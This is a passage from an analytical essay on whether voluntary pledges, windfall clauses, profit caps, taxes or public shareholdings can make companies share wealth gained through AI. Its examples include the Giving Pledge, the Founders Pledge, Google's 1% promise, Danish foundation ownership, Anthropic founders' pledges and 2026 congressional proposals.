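share given = gifts ÷ (current wealth + gifts)

This formula counts old gifts at their original value but wealth at today's value. Suppose someone with $2 billion gave away half of it in 2010, and the other $1 billion then grew by 283% to $3.83 billion. The formula gives 21%, although the donor gave away half of their wealth at the time. The Pledge does not specify how to count. It also lets signers wait until they die to give, so a living signer who has given very little has not yet broken it.

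Signers who have died are a better test. Of 22 in the United States, eight gave away at least half of their wealth. Collins and colleagues count 13 who fell short, which leaves one unaccounted for. The average share given was 43%, and some of the estates are not yet settled. Chuck Feeney, who made his money from duty-free shops, gave away his entire $8 billion fortune during his lifetime.

Even these numbers are unreliable. For people who have died, the formula counts money left in a will as a gift, but wealth at death already includes that money, so it appears twice in the denominator. Someone who died with $4 billion and left half of it to charity would score 2 ÷ (4 + 2), or 33%, and count as a failure. Collins and colleagues also seem to have applied the formula inconsistently. They credit the hotel heir Barron Hilton with giving 77%, but applying the formula to their own figures for his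 wealth and gifts produces 44%.

Even with a corrected formula, some people who promised to give away half their wealth would fall short. The banker David Rockefeller gave about $1 billion during his life and left $700 million of a $3.3 billion fortune to charity, or about 40% of his lifetime giving and final fortune combined. Most of the rest was in trusts for his children. Albert Ueltschi, who founded a flight-training business, also moved about half of his assets into trusts for his heirs before he died. His will would have left nothing to charity if the United States had had no estate tax that year. Whether someone has kept a promise to give half their wealth depends on what counts as wealth, just as the amount a company owes under a windfall clause depends on what counts as profit.

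A signer can also keep the promise without much money reaching a working charity. About 80% of the $206 billion that the 2010 signers have given went to private foundations, mostly ones that they or their relatives control. However, the median foundation established by a living signer paid out 9.2% of its assets in 2023, well above the legal minimum of about 5%.

A spokeswoman for the Pledge replied that it had "helped create new norms of generosity" and mobilised billions of dollars, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025). She did not offer a different count. The claim about norms is plausible but hard to test, because people who sign may have been planning to give anyway, and some very generous people never sign. George Soros did not sign, and he has given away 76% of his wealth, compared with 30% for Buffett, according to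 Forbes figures reported by Fortune (2026).

If the Pledge did create a norm, it now seems to be weakening. According to a New York Times count cited by The American Bazaar, 113 families signed in the first five years but only four in 2024. The investor Peter Thiel has privately urged about a dozen signers to retract their promises, according to Entrepreneur's *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows*. A signer who retracts risks some embarrassment but owes nothing.

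Some people of ordinary means also stop keeping their promises to give. Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give a tenth of their income, found in its own evaluation that members were dropping out faster than it had estimated, though those who stayed gave more over time.

### A pledge that binds

The Founders Pledge, launched in 2015, asks entrepreneurs to make a legally binding promise to give charity part of what they personally earn from selling their companies. Like a windfall clause, the promise requires payment only if the signer succeeds.

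By April 2025, Founders Pledge members had pledged more than $11.5 billion and donated more than $1.5 billion, according to the organization's *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season*. Donations had passed $2 billion by the end of its tenth year, according to its *5 Moments of Progress We’re Proud Of*. The April 2025 donations were about 13% of pledges, but the other 87% should not be counted as broken promises, because most of the pledged money is not due until a founder sells, and founders whose start-ups fail will have no proceeds to give.

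Founders Pledge passes on the money it receives fairly quickly. In 2025, it took in $359 million and made grants of $297 million. None of these totals shows how many members sold a company and then paid in full, so they can't be used to judge whether the legal obligation works. The average pledge is about $5.6 million, which is too little to justify a long legal fight with a charity.

### Google's 1%

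When Google listed its shares in 2004, Larry Page and Sergey Brin said in their letter to investors that they intended the company to give a new foundation employees' time and "approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form".

Google started well by setting aside three million shares, about 1% of the company, and by giving its foundation $90 million in 2005, 6% of that year's profit. But it ran most of its philanthropy through Google.org, a division of the company, so no independent body could demand the rest of what Google had promised.

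By the mid-2010s, Google.org described its annual giving as about $100 million in grants and $1 billion in free products. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned $16.3 billion in 2015, so the promised 1% of profit was $163 million. Google therefore fell short if only cash counts, but gave several times what it promised if products count at their list price. The promise allows either reading because it includes the words "in some form". At Alphabet's recent annual profit of $160 billion, 1% would be $1.6 billion.

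After Alphabet's share splits, the three million shares in the equity half of the promise would now be 120 million, worth tens of billions of dollars. An independent charity that had received them in 2004 and kept them would be one of the richest in the world.

### Companies that charities own

In Denmark, charitable foundations control several of the largest companies. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science and left it his brewery when he died in 1887. The foundation still controls Carlsberg. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk's shares and about 77% of the votes. These foundations do not rely on a promise to give, because they receive dividends like any other shareholder and choose the board that sets those dividends.

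The arrangement is hard to undo. Under Danish law, a founder who gives a company to a foundation cannot take it back, and the foundation needs official approval to change its charter. The companies also tend to last. Steen Thomsen and colleagues at Copenhagen Business School have estimated that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of others. Some of this gap must exist because founders usually hand over companies that are already doing well.

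But a company can survive for a long time without giving much away. The Novo Nordisk Foundation awarded grants of about $1.5 billion in 2024, roughly 1% of its assets. A foundation's share can also shrink when the company needs capital. Until 2007, the Carlsberg Foundation's charter required it to own a majority of the brewery's shares. The foundation then lowered the minimum to a quarter, provided that it kept most of the votes, so that Carlsberg could issue new shares to pay for a large acquisition. It had kept its majority for over a century, much longer than the six years that OpenAI's profit cap lasted.

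### Promises by people at AI companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that the company's co-founders had pledged to give away "80% of our wealth", as quoted in NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*. Anthropic's stock market filing describes a narrower pledge of 80% of each founder's "personal equity in Anthropic", according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The two amounts are probably almost the same for now, but they would diverge if a founder sold shares and invested the money elsewhere.

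The filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. The founders have not decided when or to whom they will give, and they may use private foundations or donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants, with no deadline for making them. The pledges are therefore legally no stronger than the Giving Pledge, though they are for 80% instead of half.

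The wealth of Anthropic's founders has grown so quickly that they could keep their promise to give away 80% of it with little loss of comfort. In January, Fortune (2026) estimated that each had about $3.7 billion, a figure that did not reflect a reported near-doubling of Anthropic's valuation. At the offering price in November, each founder's shares were worth $20 billion on average. A founder who gave away 80% of that would keep $4 billion.

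Anthropic's founders could also give away most of their shares without losing control of the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders set up holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Sataua explains that a founder can stay in that company while keeping only 2% of the shares they held at the listing. Founders elsewhere often delay giving because they lose votes with every share they give away, a reason that does not apply to Anthropic's founders.

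Anthropic employees' promises are closer to being paid. Canelakes reports an estimate that the $23 billion they have pledged would draw another $53 billion in matching shares from the company at a share price of $95. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company has already recorded a large non-cash expense for its charitable giving, which suggests that at least part of the promised money is firmer than a statement of intent. Employees cannot take back shares once they have moved them into a donor-advised fund.

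Outsiders still disagree about how much of Anthropic's stock these promises cover. Deutscher (2026), in *Elon Musk, Anthropic pledge to give away billions of dollars in shares*, puts employees' pledges and the company's Public Benefit Fund together at about 20%. Canelakes reports an estimate that includes the matching shares and implies about 9%.

Employees mostly choose their own causes. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that nonprofits in fields from global health to animal welfare hope for a share. Some AI workers have already donated $40 million to help farmed animals, prompted by a podcast, according to Fore (2026) in *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*. These may be excellent uses of the money, but they do not insure people against losing their jobs to AI.

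Anthropic's listing makes giving easier, because a charity that receives shares can sell them at a known price. But many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders cannot sell or donate some of theirs until as late as November 2027. Until then nobody can tell whether the founders are keeping their word. The share price fell from $97.17 to $87.64 over the second and third days of trading, cutting the value of the founders' pledge by about $13 billion.

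Afterwards, outsiders will be able to check some of the promises. American securities rules require directors and senior executives of listed companies to report gifts of shares within two business days, so gifts by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, should quickly become public. The Public Benefit Fund will be harder to track. It already holds 846.8 million shares, but Anthropic has announced no timetable for spending them. The fund is also a limited liability company, which Collins and colleagues found to be the least transparent kind of vehicle when they tried to trace billionaires' gifts.

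The listing may also make the fund less likely to grow. Each extra 2% the board adds comes at the expense of the other shareholders, who now include the public. ABC News, in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), expects pressure for profits to test the company's wider commitments.

Promises from other AI leaders are no firmer. Sam Altman signed the Giving Pledge in 2024. Elon Musk was an early signer. According to Deutscher, he promised $1 billion to OpenAI soon after its launch and gave $38 million. In its 2015 announcement, OpenAI attributed the $1 billion to a group of donors, so Musk's share of the shortfall is debatable. In October 2026, Musk promised one SpaceX share to every child in America, worth about $10.5 billion in total, without explaining how he would deliver them.

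### From billions to trillions

The promises with the best records are those where the giver transferred the money early and could not take it back. Feeney secretly transferred nearly everything he owned to his foundation in 1984, decades before he died, and Jacobsen's heirs could not reclaim the brewery. But people willing to do this are also the most determined to give, so the legal form does not fully explain why these promises were kept.

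Fixed dates probably also help donors keep their promises. In 2006 Buffett set aside most of his shares and began giving the Gates Foundation 5% of the remaining balance every year, on condition that it spent each gift promptly. He has kept making these payments, but the schedule did not guarantee the foundation the rest of the shares. In 2024 he decided that whatever was left at his death would go to a trust run by his children instead.

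A windfall clause also has fixed dates and a distributor to enforce them. But unless the company hands over shares when it signs, it keeps the money until payment is due, as Google did.

All of these cases are much smaller than a windfall. The 2010 signers of the Giving Pledge have given $206 billion over their lifetimes, while the company in O'Keefe and colleagues' main example would owe $488 billion in one year. The Gates Foundation, one of the largest in the world, plans to spend $9 billion to $10 billion a year.

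The Giving Pledge offers little evidence that promises become easier to keep as fortunes grow, even though a person who gives away 80% of $1 trillion still has $200 billion and need not give up any comfort. Collins and colleagues found that MacKenzie Scott, the former wife of Amazon's founder, was the only signer worth more than a few billion dollars whose wealth had fallen since signing. If a $100 billion fortune grows by 9.4% a year, its owner has to give away $9.4 billion a year, about as much as the whole Gates Foundation plans to spend, just to stop getting richer. The owner of a $1 trillion fortune would have to give away $94 billion a year. Finding good uses for that much money takes time, and the fortune keeps growing in the meantime.

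A windfall clause would pass this problem from the company to the distributor, but the company would still be tempted to refuse to pay, and the temptation would grow with the amount owed. A founder who breaks an average Founders Pledge saves $5.6 million, while a company that avoided one year's windfall payment could save almost 90,000 times as much.

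## Could voluntary promises be the default rule for wealth acquired through AI?

A default rule applies when nobody has arranged anything else. For example, if someone dies without a will, inheritance law decides which relatives get the property, and they do not have to show that the person promised them anything. Windfall clauses and profit caps cover only the AI companies that adopt them, whereas a default rule has to deal with all the others.

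### What a default rule has to do

A default rule for wealth acquired through AI has to bind companies that never agreed to it. It also has to cover every form of gain, or companies will take their gains in a form it leaves out. It has to keep applying when a company or its technology changes owners, and be hard for the company to rewrite.

People can replace the default inheritance rules by writing a will, because the property is theirs to leave. But if AI lets a company take something that nobody owned, everyone else arguably has as good a claim to it as the company does. In that case, an agreement between the company and its investors should not be enough to replace the default rule.

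| Requirement | Windfall clause | Profit cap |
|---|---|---|
| Binds companies that never agreed | No | No |
| Applies to every form of gain | No, only to reported profits | Only when the company pays the gain out |
| Survives changes of ownership | Partly: it can bind a new parent company, but not an outsider that buys the technology early | Partly: whoever buys a capped stake takes on the cap, but whoever buys the technology does not |
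| Is hard for the company to rewrite | Yes, if the distributor is independent | No: OpenAI and its investors loosened theirs and then removed it |

Better drafting could improve most of these answers, but not the ones in the first row. The companies most likely to earn a windfall also have the most reason not to sign. The version that Bova and colleagues model takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single refusal would leave no rule in place.

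A windfall clause does best on the last requirement, because the company needs the distributor's consent to change the terms. But breaking the promise may still cost the company less than keeping it.

A government could bring more companies under a windfall clause by requiring every company that wants a public contract to sign one. But the clause would then depend on the government's power, and the government could use the same power to impose a tax.

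### The case for starting with promises

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes set by democratic governments are often more legitimate than a windfall clause and that companies might comply with them more reliably. They do not present the clause as a substitute for taxation, but argue for it because the realistic alternative may be nothing. In 2020 they did not think governments could agree to tax an AI windfall and share it worldwide, whereas a company could sign a contract without waiting for anyone else.

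Such a contract could also send money to any country and encourage other companies to do the same. Better law could later replace it, because a private contract cannot stop a government from taxing. And the contract would take effect before the company grew rich enough to block a tax.

Companies have had more than six years to sign the kind of windfall clause that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, and none appears to have done so. Some have made weaker promises, such as Anthropic's plan to put 5% of its shares into a fund that it owns. Congress has done less, so voluntary promises have come faster than legislation.

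Only the companies that sign a voluntary promise have a duty to pay, although a contract can send money across borders more easily than a tax can. Suppose two companies each earn 2% of gross world product (GWP), and only one has signed. Under the illustrative windfall function, the distributor receives $268 billion a year instead of $536 billion, and the company that refused has $268 billion more than its rival to invest.

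A norm of giving may be forming, but at only about 5%. According to Quartz (2026), Sam Altman and his colleagues want each major American AI company to give 5% of its shares to a public fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil revenue. This matches Anthropic's 5%, although that may be a coincidence. If 5% comes to seem generous, it could become a ceiling. By contrast, the illustrative clause takes 10% of profits when they reach 2% of gross world product, and 34% when they reach 20%. Past pledges also suggest that norms of giving can weaken.

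### Do promises delay legislation?

A law can replace a voluntary promise only if it passes, and critics suspect that companies offer to share their wealth partly to prevent that. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, among other things. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, discusses OpenAI's offer and raises the possibility that Altman wants to befriend President Trump or win government contracts.

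Motives are hard to prove, but O'Keefe and colleagues openly recommend the windfall clause to companies as protection from heavy taxes and expropriation. They even suggest that people who expect to receive the money might press their governments to leave the company alone.

They consider a related worry that signing would make companies feel entitled to behave badly elsewhere or give them political cover. They reply that many worthwhile policies carry this risk and that the clause should be judged on its overall effect.

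The overall effect depends on how likely a tax was in the first place. Suppose a company earns 2% of GWP, or $2.56 trillion, and a tax of half its profits above 1% of GWP would raise $640 billion. The clause would raise $268 billion, and would lapse if the tax passed. Let p be the chance of the tax if the company does not sign, and δ the amount by which signing lowers that chance. On average, signing raises public benefits by

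$268 billion × (1 − p) − $372 billion × δ

where $372 billion is the difference between the tax and the clause. If p is 50%, signing does more good than harm unless it lowers the chance of the tax by more than 36 percentage points. If p is 80%, the limit is about 14 points.

This seems to favour the clause, but it assumes that the company pays. If the chance of payment is only 50%, the limit at p = 50% falls from 36 points to 13. A promise that is hard to enforce can therefore do harm even if it delays legislation only slightly. The calculation also values every dollar equally, although a national tax would mostly benefit one country and the clause could help people anywhere.

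### A resource that nobody owns

Suppose a company that has signed no promise to share its wealth uses an AI system to reach and claim a $3 trillion mineral deposit on an asteroid. The company keeps the deposit for its own later use. Investors bid up the company's total value by $3 trillion, but it reports no extra profit because it has sold nothing.

| Rule | What it takes from the company |
|---|---|
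| Windfall clause | Nothing, because the company has not signed; even a signatory would owe nothing without a profit |
| Profit cap | Nothing, because no investor has accepted a limit and the company pays nothing out |
| Tax on extreme profits | Nothing until the company sells the deposit or something made from it |
| Public shareholding of 5%, acquired earlier | No cash yet, but the public's shares gain $150 billion in value |
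| Annual tax of 2% on the company's market value | An extra $60 billion a year, which the company has to find elsewhere |
| Competition law | Nothing, unless the company unlawfully shut out its rivals |
| Duty to hand over a fifth of any unowned resource it takes | A fifth of the deposit, worth $600 billion |

Rules based on profit do not capture the gain, possibly for decades, while rules based on the company's value capture it as long as investors know about the deposit. If the company is privately owned and keeps the deposit secret, a tax on market value may not capture the gain either.

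The duty in the last row applies when the company takes the resource, whether or not the company ever sells anything or has outside shareholders. A ban on taking the deposit before there is wider agreement would better protect other people's claims, but would leave the minerals unused in the meantime.

Collecting a fifth of the deposit itself would avoid arguments about its price. Taxes of this kind have some precedent. An essay for the LPE Project, a forum for legal scholars, recounts that in 1929 the US Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to reseed the beds of Chesapeake Bay.

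Enforcement would be harder. A claim to the deposit is worth $3 trillion only if other people respect it or the company can keep them away. Governments could refuse to recognise the claim, or ban trade in the minerals, until the company hands over the required share. But one country might recognise the claim to attract the company, so the countries where the company does most of its business would have to act together. And a company that wanted the minerals only for its own machines in space might not need anyone's recognition.

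The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood wrote in a January 2026 article for Brookings, an American think tank, that it may become desirable in the longer term to tax the resources that AI systems themselves accumulate. (Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) The working paper behind the article, *Public finance in the age of AI*, treats the tax as a harvesting problem, because taking more now leaves less to grow.

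Suppose a system holds resources worth $3 trillion that grow by 10% a year. An 8% annual tax on those holdings raises $240 billion in the first year but slows their growth to 2%. A 2% tax raises only $60 billion at first, but the holdings grow at 8%, so after about 24 years it brings in more each year. The best rate depends on how much people value money now compared with money later, and people who have just lost their wages may not be able to wait 24 years.

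### Taxes, public shareholdings and competition law

The main compulsory alternatives to a windfall clause fail in different places:

| | Tax on extreme profits | Public shareholding or wealth fund | Competition law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every company within the government's reach that reports enough profit | Every company that has to hand over shares | Companies that break the rules on competition |
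| Timing | After the company earns the profit | Before the windfall, if the public gets its shares early | Before or after, but cases can take years |
| Enforcement | Tax officials can audit the company and seize its property | The fund owns its shares, but may have to wait for dividends | Courts can fine a company or break it up |
| Reach across borders | Companies can move profits abroad, and the money mostly stays at home | Usually covers companies at home and pays citizens | Can reach foreign companies that sell in the country |

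The great advantage of a tax over a windfall clause is that it would bind companies that have promised nothing. But a tax on profits, like a windfall clause, collects nothing until a company is profitable. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Even profitable companies can pay far less than the official rate of 21%. Ramzanali cites effective rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon. A windfall clause based on companies' financial statements would be unaffected by most of the tax breaks behind these figures, and a windfall tax could use the same basis.

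Existing taxes may also raise less money just as people need more help. About three-quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour. If AI reduced the revenue from those taxes by a third, total federal tax revenue would fall by about a quarter.

Some proposals would tax AI use instead of profit, for instance by charging for each token, the small unit of text that a language model reads or writes. Such a tax would raise money even from unprofitable companies. But Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes an expert who doubts that anyone can reliably define a token. A developer could halve its bill by redesigning its model so that each token carried twice as much text. Korinek and Lockwood also want governments to distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use for investment, because taxing investment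 slows economic growth.

In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu argues against designing taxes for "outlandish" AI scenarios. Muresianu would instead shift towards taxing consumption and reform unemployment insurance, because these changes would make sense however AI develops. This is good advice if people keep earning and spending much as they do now. But Korinek and Lockwood warn in a working paper that AI able to do almost all valuable work could gradually erode both labour income and human consumption as tax bases. They and Muresianu disagree more about how capable AI will become than about tax policy.

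Public shareholdings capture gains that never appear as profit, and they can start before anyone earns a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues considered a fund that would buy shares in AI companies and give everyone a vote and a dividend. They thought it would be extremely expensive and company boards would resist it. Many boards can use a "poison pill", which lets other shareholders buy cheap new shares when one investor's stake passes a limit, often 10% to 15%. Alphabet's structure makes it impossible to buy meaningful control. A fund with large stakes in several rivals could also face problems under competition law.

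A government could avoid the cost of buying shares by requiring companies to hand them over. But it would then profit from the growth of companies it also has to regulate. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that even 2% of a company worth $3 trillion is $60 billion. A government with such a stake could reduce the value of its own shares by stopping the release of a dangerous model.

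Competition law could prevent a windfall by helping rivals to keep prices low. But American law allows a company to be large or to have a monopoly, as long as it does not gain or protect that monopoly by unlawful means. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that this leaves a gap if AI is a natural monopoly, an industry in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several. Lower prices also do little for people with no income.

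### What has been proposed

The most far-reaching American proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time 50% tax in shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business, and the bill includes rules against moving abroad to escape the tax.

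The asteroid example shows a gap in the sales threshold. A company that used its AI only for itself and had less than $200 million in sales would owe no shares, however much wealth it accumulated.

Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, but the fund could not sell its shares. Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion, so spending 5% would require $350 billion a year in dividends, or about $1,000 for each American. Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total, about 85% of the estimated annual pre-tax profits of Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and Apple combined. Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

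The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional. O'Keefe and colleagues had similarly warned that a government that takes shares may owe compensation. The LPE Project essay replies that a tax can be paid in shares, just as taxes were once paid in oyster shells. A court might still treat shares differently, because owning half of a company brings votes and seats on its board.

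Other members of Congress have proposed narrower taxes. Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax certain uses of AI, especially when they lead to job cuts, according to Thomson Reuters. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the revenue would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Senator Mark Kelly's plan would tax technology companies to help with job losses, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden has concentrated on data centres. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel criticize lawmakers for arguing about which tax to adopt before deciding what it is for.

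| Proposal | Rate or size | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's wealth fund | 50% of shares, once | Bill sent to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June 2026 |
| Casar's tax | Excise tax on AI tokens | House bill |
| Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Taxes on technology companies | Proposed in September 2026 |
| Wyden's data centre plan | An excise tax and smaller tax breaks for new data centres | Proposed in August 2026 |
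| OpenAI's stake for the public | 5% of each major American AI company | In very early talks in July 2026; may need an act of Congress |
| White House stakes in AI companies | Voluntary, with no published percentage | No published details by July 2026 |
| Canada Strong Fund | C$25 billion of public money | Launched in April 2026 |
| British sovereign AI fund | £500 million of public money | Launched in 2026 |

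None of the American proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Canadian figure and the date of the Sanders bill's referral come from Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026).

President Trump ordered the creation of a general American sovereign wealth fund in February 2025. His administration has since taken direct stakes in more than a dozen companies, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. His idea for AI companies is voluntary, so it would have the same gap in coverage as a windfall clause.

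The British and Canadian funds already exist, but they buy stakes with taxpayers' money rather than claim a share of companies' windfalls. The British fund's £500 million, about $675 million, would have bought 0.045% of Anthropic at its offering price.

AI companies have supported some compulsory measures in principle. OpenAI suggested a "public wealth fund" in April 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in June that governments could pay for long-term income support by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains. Neither statement commits the company to pay anything, but both make it harder for the companies to argue later that such taxes are unreasonable.

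### When should a tax replace the clause?

If one of these taxes passed, a company that had signed a windfall clause might have to pay twice. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively recommend that an "appropriate" tax replace the clause. They think this should include a well-designed global tax with broad legitimacy, but not a badly designed national one.

Most real taxes would fall in between. Suppose a company earning 2% of GWP owes the distributor $268 billion, and its home country introduces a 20% tax on profits above 1% of GWP, which raises $256 billion. If the tax replaces the clause and the government spends it all at home, people in other countries lose everything they would have received. If the company owes both, it pays $524 billion, or about a fifth of its profits, on top of ordinary taxes.

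A partial credit could help by letting the company subtract from its windfall payment only the part of the tax that benefits people outside the taxing country. If the government spent a tenth of the tax revenue abroad, the credit would be about $26 billion and the distributor would still get $242 billion. But people in the taxing country also have a claim on the distributor's money, so a fair credit should probably cover some domestic spending too.

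O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that anyone can write the right test into the contract in advance. They suggest that once a tax exists, the company could ask for the clause to be set aside, perhaps before an independent global body of legal and ethical experts. This avoids predicting future tax law, but everyone involved would want to influence the choice of experts. The distributor would lose income whenever the company won, and governments might refuse to let a private panel judge the legitimacy of their taxes. The panel would also have to decide how global a tax must be to qualify. A tax adopted by 150 countries might cover very little of the windfall if the United States and China stayed out.

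The company could also exploit the replacement rule. A global tax of 5% on profits above 1% of GWP would cost the company in this example $64 billion. If that tax replaced the clause, the company would save $204 billion a year, giving it a strong reason to lobby for a weak global tax. The panel would have to consider how much a tax raises as well as who supports it. The contract should also suspend the clause rather than cancel it. Otherwise, the company could support a tax to escape the clause and then campaign to repeal the tax.

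### Who controls the AI?

Even if every company signed and obeyed a windfall clause, the same owners would still decide what technology to build, whom to sell it to and which jobs to automate, though they would have less money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this objection. They address who should benefit from advanced AI and leave open who should control it. If a company paid the distributor in shares, O'Keefe and colleagues would make those shares non-voting.

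They reply that the wealth is worth sharing whoever controls the technology, and that a less wealthy company would have less political power. The distributor could also fund organisations that oppose the company's lobbying. This seems right, but a company that had given away a tenth of $2.56 trillion would still have $2.3 trillion a year, far more than it needs to dominate a political debate.

Sanders wants the public to have votes as well as money. His fund would hold voting shares and have representatives on companies' boards, so that the public could "stand up and say no" to harmful developments. A seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund. The fund could stop a company from automating jobs too quickly, which no windfall clause could do.

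Public control also has dangers. A president who appointed the fund's board could gain influence over every leading AI company in the country and use it against political opponents. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that even a 5% stake would give the government a financial interest in whether OpenAI can release a model. The fund would also answer only to American voters. People in other countries, who may lose their jobs to the same systems, would have no vote in it and no right to its dividends.
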